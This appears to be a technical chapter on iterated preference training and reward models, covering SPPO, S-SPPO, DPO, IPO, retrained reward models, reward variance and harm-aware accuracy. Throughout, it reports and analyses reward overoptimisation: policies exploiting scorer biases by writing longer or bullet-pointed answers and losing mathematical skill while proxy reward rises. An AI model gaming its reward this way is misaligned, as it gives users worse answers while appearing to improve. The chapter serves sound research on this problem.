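Developers train in rounds partly because drawing new pairs from the latest policy limits how far its answers drift from those in the training data. However, the reward model usually stays the same, so it scores the pairs in every round the same way.

For a scalar reward model, the formula for the optimal policy shows what this repetition does. One round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant. If the new policy then becomes the reference policy, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After T rounds,

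π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A single round with β/T in place of β would produce the same policy. In the bread example with β = 1, the odds of C against A grow by a factor of 2.5 in one round and about 15 in three. Under ideal training, then, extra rounds only loosen the KL penalty and move the policy further along the overoptimisation curve. Real training falls short of this ideal because each round covers only a sample of prompts and answers. A later round can therefore still teach the policy preferences that the scorer had from the start.

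### The SPPO update

Wu and colleagues designed their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), for repeated rounds. It replaces the score with a win probability: P(y beats π_t | x) is the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from the current policy π_t. The ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t | x))

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy gives each of the five bread answers 20% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns their scores into probabilities. C then beats the policy's answers 78% of the time, A 64% and D 15%. With η = 1, one update raises the odds of C against A by 15%.

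To train a language model towards this update, SPPO minimises the average of a squared error:

( log[π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)] − η · (P̂(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2) )²

P̂ estimates an answer's win probability by averaging over the sampled answers. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its current probability. With η = 1, C should become 1.33 times as probable and D 0.71 times as probable.

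Each answer has its own target, so the policy can't reduce the loss just by making D less probable, as it can with DPO. SPPO also sets a larger target for a clear win than for a narrow one, while DPO treats them the same. A scorer that is far too confident can therefore harm the policy under SPPO even if it ranks the two answers correctly.

The term 1/2 replaces a normalising constant that takes a lot of computation to estimate. Wu and colleagues show that 1/2 is correct if both answers are equally likely to win every comparison. If the answers have a strict order and η is 1,000, the value they used, the correct constant is close to 1. The practical loss is therefore only loosely related to the ideal update. Fully minimising this loss at η = 1,000 would also require making C about 10^123 times as probable, which is impossible unless C's starting probability was below 10^−123. In practice,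 the learning rate and the length of training limit the change.

### An equilibrium of PairRM's preferences

SPPO treats training as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. A policy is an equilibrium if no other policy can beat it more than half the time. An equilibrium exists even if the preferences form a loop, with answer A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If those three preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

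Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium. They measure the remaining distance as a gap, where 0.1 means that the strongest rival wins 55% of comparisons against the average policy. Their bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that training carries out each update exactly and that η is on the order of 1/√T.

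The experiment met neither of the theorem's conditions on η and T. It used η = 1,000, ran for three rounds and evaluated each round's policy rather than the average of all rounds. With η = 1,000, the inequality behind the proof allows a gap of at least 0.999 after any number of rounds, and the largest possible gap is 1. The theorem motivates the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from the benchmarks.

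Even a perfect equilibrium would be an equilibrium only for the scorer's preferences, which came from PairRM in the experiment. If PairRM prefers C to every other bread answer, the equilibrium policy always gives C, including its false tip. If 80% of people prefer A to C, a policy that always gives A would beat the equilibrium policy in 80% of human comparisons, and further rounds wouldn't change that.

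If the probability PairRM gives to one answer beating another is always within ε of the share of people who prefer that answer, no other policy can win more than 1/2 + ε of human comparisons against the equilibrium policy under PairRM. Only the average error on comparisons with the equilibrium policy's answers matters, not the error on comparisons with the starting policy's.

### Three rounds with PairRM

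In a 2024 experiment, Wu and colleagues used two starting policies, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They divided about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one part per round. In each round, the latest policy generated five answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst, as ranked by PairRM. They also used PairRM to choose the training settings, keeping those with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

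They ran DPO and IPO in rounds with the same scorer, prompts and selection procedure. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, with win rates and GSM8K accuracy in percent and answer lengths in characters.

| Measure and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Length-controlled win rate, DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
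| Length-controlled win rate, IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| Answer length, SPPO | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Answer length, DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Answer length, IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| GSM8K, SPPO | 41.93 | 43.82 | 44.35 | 42.68 |
| GSM8K, DPO | 41.93 | 40.33 | 39.95 | 32.30 |
| GSM8K, IPO | 41.93 | 43.75 | 39.20 | 37.45 |

With Llama-3-8B as the starting policy, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and finally 38.77%.

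Wu and colleagues also tried a cruder estimate of the win probability, comparing each training answer only with itself and the other answer in its pair instead of with all five. The third-round win rate was 28.26% rather than 28.53%, and answers stayed shorter, at 1,961 characters. This fits the earlier finding that policies tolerate imprecise scores fairly well.

### What shrinking gains show

SPPO's gains on Mistral-7B were 7.7 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The policy may be approaching a ceiling, but there are other possible explanations. The first round may correct common stylistic faults that are easy to learn to avoid. In later rounds, the best and worst of five answers may be closer in quality, which would leave the pairs with less contrast and more wrong labels.

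The last gain is also about the size of the standard error, which is up to 1.6 points for a win rate near 28% on 805 instructions. Nor do gains shrink consistently across models and tests. Llama-3-8B gained 3.4 points in the second round and 3.6 in the third. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B went from 12.6% to 18.7%, 20.4% and 23.3%, gaining more in the third round than in the second.

SPPO's third round reached a win rate of 28.53%, which was still below the limit of what PairRM's scoring could achieve, wherever that limit lies. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers by the third-round policy, the win rate rose to 32.13%, so its scoring still contained useful information that three rounds of training had not passed on. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reached 30.84% by training alone, with the same starting policy, prompts and scorer.

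### When later rounds make the policy worse

DPO and IPO peaked earlier with the same scorer, and IPO's win rate fell after the first round. PairRM's rankings did not reflect this decline, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare the finished models, it ranked the later model above the earlier one for every method. It also ranked the last IPO model above the last SPPO model, although the IPO model's length-controlled win rate was more than 8 points lower.

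Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success with PairRM to a bias towards long answers. IPO's answers grew by 65% over the three rounds, and their raw win rate with the benchmark's judge, before the length correction, rose from 20.77% after the first round to 22.47% after the third. But the evidence for the bias is indirect, and when PairRM chose the best of 16 answers from the untrained Mistral model, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. PairRM may favour length only in some kinds of answer, or training may have lengthened the answers for some other reason.

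DPO's third-round answers were only slightly longer than SPPO's, so length can't explain DPO's decline. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 10 points, mostly in the last round. GSM8K scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, though a change in answer format can also lower them. Scores on the other five tests on the same leaderboard changed by less than 2 points. Apparently, the policy could lose mathematical skill without lowering its proxy reward from PairRM.

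Training settings may have made these declines worse. Settings that exploit PairRM's errors produce a high PairRM win rate, so a developer who selects by that measure will tend to pick them. Snorkel, a public model also trained with three rounds of DPO using PairRM, reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.39%, four points above Wu and colleagues' DPO model, so the comparison between methods depends partly on how each was tuned. Snorkel's GSM8K accuracy, 36.77%, was also below the starting policy's.

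### Does best-of-16 rule out overoptimisation?

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO did not overoptimise PairRM. They reason that if the policy had learned to exploit PairRM, choosing answers by its scores should no longer help. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers still raised the third-round SPPO policy's win rate by 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 points for the starting policy.

But the test compares answers from the same policy, so it can't detect a fault that all of them share. Suppose training has taught a policy to add three paragraphs of padding to every answer. PairRM can still pick the best explanation from 16 padded answers, so best-of-16 improves the result even though training has made every answer worse.

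The Snorkel model's results show that the test does little to distinguish between models. Its answers averaged 2,736 characters, close to the length of IPO's, and its GSM8K accuracy had dropped by 5 points, yet best-of-16 still improved its win rate by 3.6 points, as much as SPPO's. Wu and colleagues give no best-of-16 results for their IPO model or their third-round DPO model, whose win rates had fallen. If best-of-16 improved those models too, that would show the test can't detect overoptimisation.

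Under overoptimisation, true reward rises before it falls, so detecting the fall requires checking each round with a measure other than the reward model. The rising AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results for Mistral-7B are therefore better evidence for SPPO than the best-of-16 results are.

For Llama-3-8B, the outside measures moved in different directions. Chen and colleagues report that SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0% to 30.1% and then 29.8% over the three rounds, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose. Its MT-Bench score, out of 10, fell from 8.01 to 7.93. The Arena-Hard drop of 1.2 points on 500 queries is within the margin of error, though Chen and colleagues call it a severe collapse. It may be the start of a decline, but confirming that would require further rounds.

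### Overconfidence about similar answers

SPPO's targets depend on PairRM's confidence, and Chen and colleagues found that this confidence is often misplaced. They turned the chosen and rejected answers into vectors with a small language model and used cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how close the answers were in meaning. PairRM often gave one answer a clear win even when the similarity was above 0.9.

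Their method, S-SPPO, moves the win probability towards 1/2 as the similarity S increases:

P_c = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂ − 1/2)

Suppose PairRM gives the chosen answer a win probability of 0.9. The corrected probability is 0.82 if the answers have a similarity of 0.2, and 0.52 if they have a similarity of 0.95. In the second case, with η = 1,000, the correction lowers the target for the logarithm of the probability ratio from 400 to 20.

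S-SPPO also penalises the policy if its internal representations of the two answers are too alike. Chen and colleagues worry that weaker targets alone would leave the policy unable to tell similar answers apart. The penalty is the inner product of the two answers' normalised final-layer vectors, multiplied by a weight λ. The method worked best with λ between about 0.1 and 1.

The table compares both methods on AlpacaEval, using length-controlled win rates from the same judge:

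| Starting policy and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 24.28 | 28.22 | 30.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 31.33 | 37.07 | 40.95 |

S-SPPO started slightly behind SPPO but overtook it in the second round. This would make sense if a policy's answers become more alike during training, making overconfident comparisons more harmful. On Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO's Arena-Hard result rose from 30.0% to 31.5% over the rounds, and its MT-Bench score rose from 8.03 to 8.22. Its answers were longer than SPPO's (2,287 characters against 2,066), which probably accounts for much of the larger difference in raw win rate (46.5% against 39.9%).

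To separate the effects of the method's two parts, Chen and colleagues removed each in turn and evaluated the third-round Llama model with a newer judge, which gives higher win rates. Plain SPPO scored 44.79%, SPPO with the penalty 45.20%, SPPO with the corrected probabilities 46.16%, and the full method 47.46%. Three models for measuring similarity gave results between 46.9% and 47.7%. The figure for plain SPPO comes from the publicly released model rather than a new run in the same setup, so some of the difference may come from other details of training.

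The correction weakens PairRM's preferences without reversing any. Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected probabilities still define a game of the same kind, with its own equilibrium. If PairRM prefers one answer to all others, the equilibrium policy still always gives that answer after the correction. In such cases, S-SPPO changes the path of training but not the policy it leads towards.

Answers with similar meanings can also differ in quality. Answer F in the bread example differs from C only in correcting the false tip about the freezer. A scorer that recognised the error would prefer F, but the two answers are so similar that S-SPPO would nearly erase this preference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mathematics, where a single minus sign can decide whether an answer is right, but point out that S-SPPO can at worst weaken the signal, not reverse it. In their tests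 on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO scored 78.9%, compared with 78.2% for SPPO and 76.4% for the starting policy. Wu and colleagues had measured a one-point drop for SPPO on the same problems, so differences this small depend on the test setup.

### Prompts that teach little

Selecting prompts can also improve results without changing the reward model. Xiao and colleagues kept only the easiest 30% of the UltraFeedback prompts, those whose answers had the highest mean reward, and trained with DPO for one round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard.

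| Training prompts | Tulu 3, AlpacaEval | Tulu 3, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.37 | 38.8 | 29.24 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.48 | 34.1 | 27.88 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89 | 40.1 | 31.43 | 23.1 |

Training on 30% of the data thus gave better results than training on all of it. Xiao and colleagues chose that share by trying several values on AlpacaEval, which may inflate the results on that benchmark. The gains on Arena-Hard were smaller. With two other reward models, the same selection raised Tulu's AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 and 3.1 points.

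Several attempts to make use of the hard prompts failed. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later lowered the win rate slightly, to 33.78%. For the hardest prompts, Xiao and colleagues tried choosing the best of 20 answers instead of five, and two versions of this scored 33.64% and 33.17%. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, supplied the chosen answers, one version scored 34.41% and the other only 26.08%.

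Xiao and colleagues conclude that the policy's capacity is the limit, because improving the chosen answers did not help. In support of this, the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy learned about equally well from hard and easy prompts with the same reward model. But a low mean reward could come from the policy answering badly or from the reward model underrating good answers to those prompts. The difficulty rankings from two reward models had a correlation of 0.72, so the measure isn't specific to one model, though both models could share an error. Measuring how accurately the reward models rank answers to hard prompts would help separate the two causes.

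The result suggests another reason why gains might shrink over repeated rounds. Wu and colleagues split their prompts without regard to difficulty, so each round may have included many prompts from which the policy learned little. If so, a plateau would depend on the prompts as well as on PairRM.

### How the scorer's training data go out of date

Generating new answers in every round keeps the training pairs close to what the policy currently writes. The scorer's training data stays the same, so the mismatch between that data and the policy's answers can grow with every round. IPO's average answer grew from about 1,700 characters after the first round to about 2,700 after the second. A scorer that had rarely compared such long answers would have to extrapolate, and the policy would then train on the extrapolated scores.

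The errors can also compound. If the scorer overrates a phrase, the first round of training makes it more common in the second round's samples, so the scorer has more opportunities to reward it. Once nearly every answer contains the phrase, it no longer separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, and the loss stops making it more likely. But the phrase stays common because no comparison penalizes it.

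The obvious remedy is to label some of the new answers and retrain the reward model before each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaces the human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, the retrained reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the large reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against this new reward model by reinforcement learning.

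In the main setup, the policy restarted from its original version in every round, so with an unchanged reward model each round would have repeated the first. This makes the first round a natural baseline. In that round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round.

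Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The distributions of the two rewards also drifted apart again at high KL divergences, even where their averages were close.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. Training each reward model on all labels collected so far worked best. But it also used the most data, with four times as many comparisons in the last round as in the first, and more data is known to delay overoptimisation. The other two methods kept the amount of data constant; one used only the newest labels and the other sampled from all rounds. Both still did much better than the first round, so up-to-date comparisons help even when their number stays the same.

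Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than pooling all the labels. Averaging the models' scores or weights gave about the same results as using only the latest model. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

The policy each round started from mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable, although it discarded the gains from earlier rounds. When each round continued from the last policy, as in SPPO, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, despite newly trained reward models. Its answers had become less varied, leaving few differences for a better reward model to score. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs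 that had overoptimised most did not recover.

SPPO improved for three rounds even though each round continued from the last, so continuing isn't always harmful. It also trained far more cautiously, keeping the policy from the first pass over the prompts in each round, while Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty and deliberately trained their policies past the peak. Their models are very small by current standards, and their retrained reward models had fresh labels from the same source that defined true reward. A developer who relies on PairRM has no such source and would have to pay for human labels or trust another model's judgement.

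## Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

A developer who cannot pay for new labels can switch to a better reward model. To measure the effect, one would have two reward models score the same answers, train a copy of the policy on each model's labels, and compare the copies. Few experiments isolate the reward model this well, and most of them use reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs.

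### One set of answers, two scorers

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the scorer of self-generated pairs while testing a new training method. SimPO's loss, which uses no reference model, is

L = −log σ( β/|y⁺| · log π(y⁺ | x) − β/|y⁻| · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the answers, and PairRM chose the pairs, as in SPPO. One pass of SimPO over these pairs raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 32.1% and Llama's from 26.0% to 44.7%. Meng and colleagues report significantly better results when ArmoRM ranked the answers instead. ArmoRM, which builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, is about 20 times as large as PairRM. It also scores answers one at a time rather than in pairs, so the swap doesn't show which difference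 helped.

Their strongest model combined ArmoRM with a different policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, whose win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. It also climbed from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, so the gain was not just the result of a scoring bias shared by ArmoRM and the benchmark's judge. But comparing this 21.3-point gain with Llama's 18.7-point gain using PairRM doesn't isolate ArmoRM's contribution, because the policy changed too.

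With the scorer held fixed, the training method made a large difference. All the methods in this table trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same PairRM labels (figures in percent):

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SLiC | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 50.7 |

PairRM's labels were good enough for a gain of almost 19 points, but training with SLiC gained less than one point from them. A disappointing result is therefore poor evidence that the reward model has reached its limit. Results also vary between studies that use the same method. With Mistral-7B and PairRM, DPO reached 26.8% here in a single pass, while Wu and colleagues' DPO runs peaked at 24.2% over three rounds.

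The three methods that gained most on AlpacaEval also lost most in mathematics. PairRM's labels can't fully explain these losses, because CPO used the same labels and lost only about one point. CPO also trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. Meng and colleagues suspect that the losses come from the training data, the settings or a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts.

### Reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters

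*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, compares reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct. On *RewardBench* (2024), they ranked 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% of answer pairs correctly. In many of the benchmark's pairs, the worse answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

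Each reward model then scored answers for the same reinforcement-learning procedure on the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard with style control, a correction that separates an answer's content from its style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored much higher without this correction than with it. That policy had learned to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths stayed far more stable under the largest reward model. The two reward models are only three points apart on RewardBench, a gap too small to suggest this difference in behaviour.

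The policy trained with the largest reward model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a 30-problem mathematics competition for school students. This is a difference of roughly one problem. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues had kept mathematics and competitive programming out of the prompts for this stage because a program can check the answers more reliably than a reward model can. In an early experiment that included mathematics prompts, AIME25 accuracy fell by 2%.

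A developer can partly make up for a weak reward model by stabilizing training. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Wang and colleagues extended this to 950 steps by averaging the loss over answers rather than tokens and compressing rewards into the range from −1 to 1 so that no single score could dominate. The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6% to 50.8%, but only from 43.1% to 45.8% with style control, and AIME25 accuracy fell from 52.6% to 51.2%. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures.

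Even the largest reward model made a policy worse at one skill. Using it to train a different policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, raised the Arena-Hard score from 70.0% to 90.1%. But it lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits, from 70.8% to 50.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to an overlap between training and test prompts, and to a reward model that gives higher scores to qualities people like even where they conflict with strict instructions. Later stages, one of which used a rule-based checker for such instructions, brought the final IFEval score to 90.2%. A different kind of scorer fixed the problem here, although Wang and colleagues think a stronger reward model might also avoid it.

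### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the highest score did not guarantee the best policy. They suspect that differences between scores above 90% hardly matter, and that a reward model's weak points matter more.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *R-Align*. They compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving their verdict: RRM-32B, which specialises in judging answers, and Qwen3-14B, a general model. The two models ranked pairs with almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% respectively on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. Lai and colleagues then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy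 trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

Their explanation is that a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and gives advice in bullet points, while the other lectures about anxiety. The judge prefers the sympathetic answer because its bullet points are easy to scan. The label is right, but a policy trained on many such pairs will learn to write bullet points, much as the length bonus in the earlier Gaussian example led the policy to write more.

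To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59.0% rested on a reason that did not match, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The fidelity score counts only verdicts with both the right label and the right reason:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason)

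This gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give better reasons. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct labels alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when the label and the reason were both right raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share of wrong reasons to 29.2%. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with the untrained judge, 59.4 with the judge trained on labels, and 61.7 with the judge trained on labels and reasons.

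Across all the judges tested, label accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average result, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. With only seven judges, the policy collapse under RRM-32B strongly affects these figures. For the other six, the correlations calculated from the published results are 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Label accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide among these closely related judges, but it did not predict the collapse under RRM-32B.

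A written explanation also may not give the real cause of a verdict. A model may base its verdict on length and then write a sensible justification. Scalar reward models can't be tested this way because they write no explanations.

Doubts about accuracy predate this experiment, as in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?* (2024). *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones, as judged by independent, highly accurate models. It also reports that training with moderately accurate reward models was more balanced and stable. This doesn't imply that errors are useful in themselves, because reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, such as how widely their scores vary.

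### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. They add a second property, reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over answers that the current policy is likely to give:

Var = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)², with y drawn from π

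Here r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If the policy gives each of the five bread answers 20% of the time, r̄ is 1.2 and the variance is 2.14. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance depends only on the distances between them.

The connection with learning speed is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each possible answer. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Without a KL penalty, the slope of the average reward with respect to an answer's number is

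π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄)

The slope of the expected score for each answer is the answer's probability π times the difference between its score and the average. If the likely answers all score about the same, every slope is small, because the likely answers score close to the average and the other answers have low probability. The sum of the squared slopes is at most the variance of the scores, since π² is never larger than π. The steepest possible slope is therefore no greater than the standard deviation, so when the variance is low, the expected score is nearly flat where the policy starts training.

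Flat ground at the start could still become steep after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. For ordinary language models, they prove that raising the average reward on a prompt by a given amount takes at least

time ≥ constant · Var^(−1/3)

where Var is the average variance over the training prompts at the start. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by ten. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy reward.

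A perfectly accurate reward model can give scores with very low variance. Suppose one gives the bread answers A, C, E, B and D the scores 1.02, 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. The order is right, but the variance is 0.0002. Multiplying all scores by 100 would increase the variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance can still be low after rescaling if the large score differences only involve answers that the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish.

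Conversely, a very inaccurate scorer can train a policy quickly. If a scorer puts A far above the other four answers but ranks those four in reverse order, it gets only four of the ten pairs right, the ones that include A. Training still moves the policy towards A. With more possible answers, the accuracy of such a scorer approaches zero. For the simplified policy, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it fast. These are constructed extremes, but at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy well and others badly.

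The theorem limits how soon a policy can reach a given gain, not how large the gain can eventually be. With enough training, an accurate scorer that trains the policy slowly may improve it more than an error-prone scorer that trains it quickly. As with noisy checkers, a fixed training budget can make slow learning hard to distinguish from a lower limit on the final gain.

But with a KL penalty, a narrow spread of rewards can limit the gains. Under the optimal policy for β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.01 between A and C raises the odds of A over C by only 11%, however long training lasts. The developer can remove this limit by lowering β, without improving the reward model.

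### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, with varying shares of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The remaining prompts had ready-made answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences. The table shows each scorer's properties at the start of training, on a common scale:

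| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

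The perfectly accurate scorer with compressed differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the trained reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy, and it could fall. Policies trained with more accurate scorers tended to reach the same true reward with less KL divergence.

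After one epoch, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback answers. The comparison includes a scorer that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlations do not show that accuracy does harm. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

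They then used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model depended on the policy. High reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are accurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but its low accuracy kept the true reward from rising as much.

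These results apply to reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly. Best-of-n uses only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, as Razin and colleagues note. The same should hold for labelling DPO pairs. A narrow spread of scores can still make these labels unreliable if the scorer gives whole-number ratings that tie, or if random errors are large compared with the real differences between responses.

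### Errors that harm, and errors that help

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine how each error affects a policy during reinforcement learning. Their theory, which covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

An error is usually benign if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, because training makes such an answer less likely whether its score is low or very low. The exception is an excellent answer scored that low, which the policy then fails to learn. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign, because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

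Some errors are, surprisingly, beneficial. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%. The average reward is then −0.44. By the slope formula above, the slope for the best answer is 0.01 · 1.44 = 0.014, and the slope for the mediocre answer is 0.30 · 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as large. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre answer first. Once it gives that answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, all the slopes are close to zero, and training stalls.

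If a scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the policy gives the best answer rarely enough at the start. If the two answers have so much in common that learning one also makes the other more likely, the mediocre answer may not be an obstacle.

By the same reasoning, a bad answer can permanently mislead the policy if it scores higher than the best answer. Less obviously, a bad answer that scores only somewhat above average can still slow the policy's progress toward the best answer if it is common enough at the start of training.

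Shang and colleagues showed this trap in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two checkable constraints each, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could get it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both versions tended to work well. In further tests, half points sometimes succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so the policy's starting probabilities of meeting the constraints don't alone determine which reward works better.

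For reward models, Shang and colleagues turn the theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it counts a wrongly ordered pair as an error only if the worse answer scores above the policy's average. With the original bread scores, ranking C above A counts as an error because C's score of 3.0 is above the average of 1.2. If the reward model instead gave D 0.5 points, just above B, the average would be 1.54. Ranking D above B would then not count as an error, because D's score is below that average.

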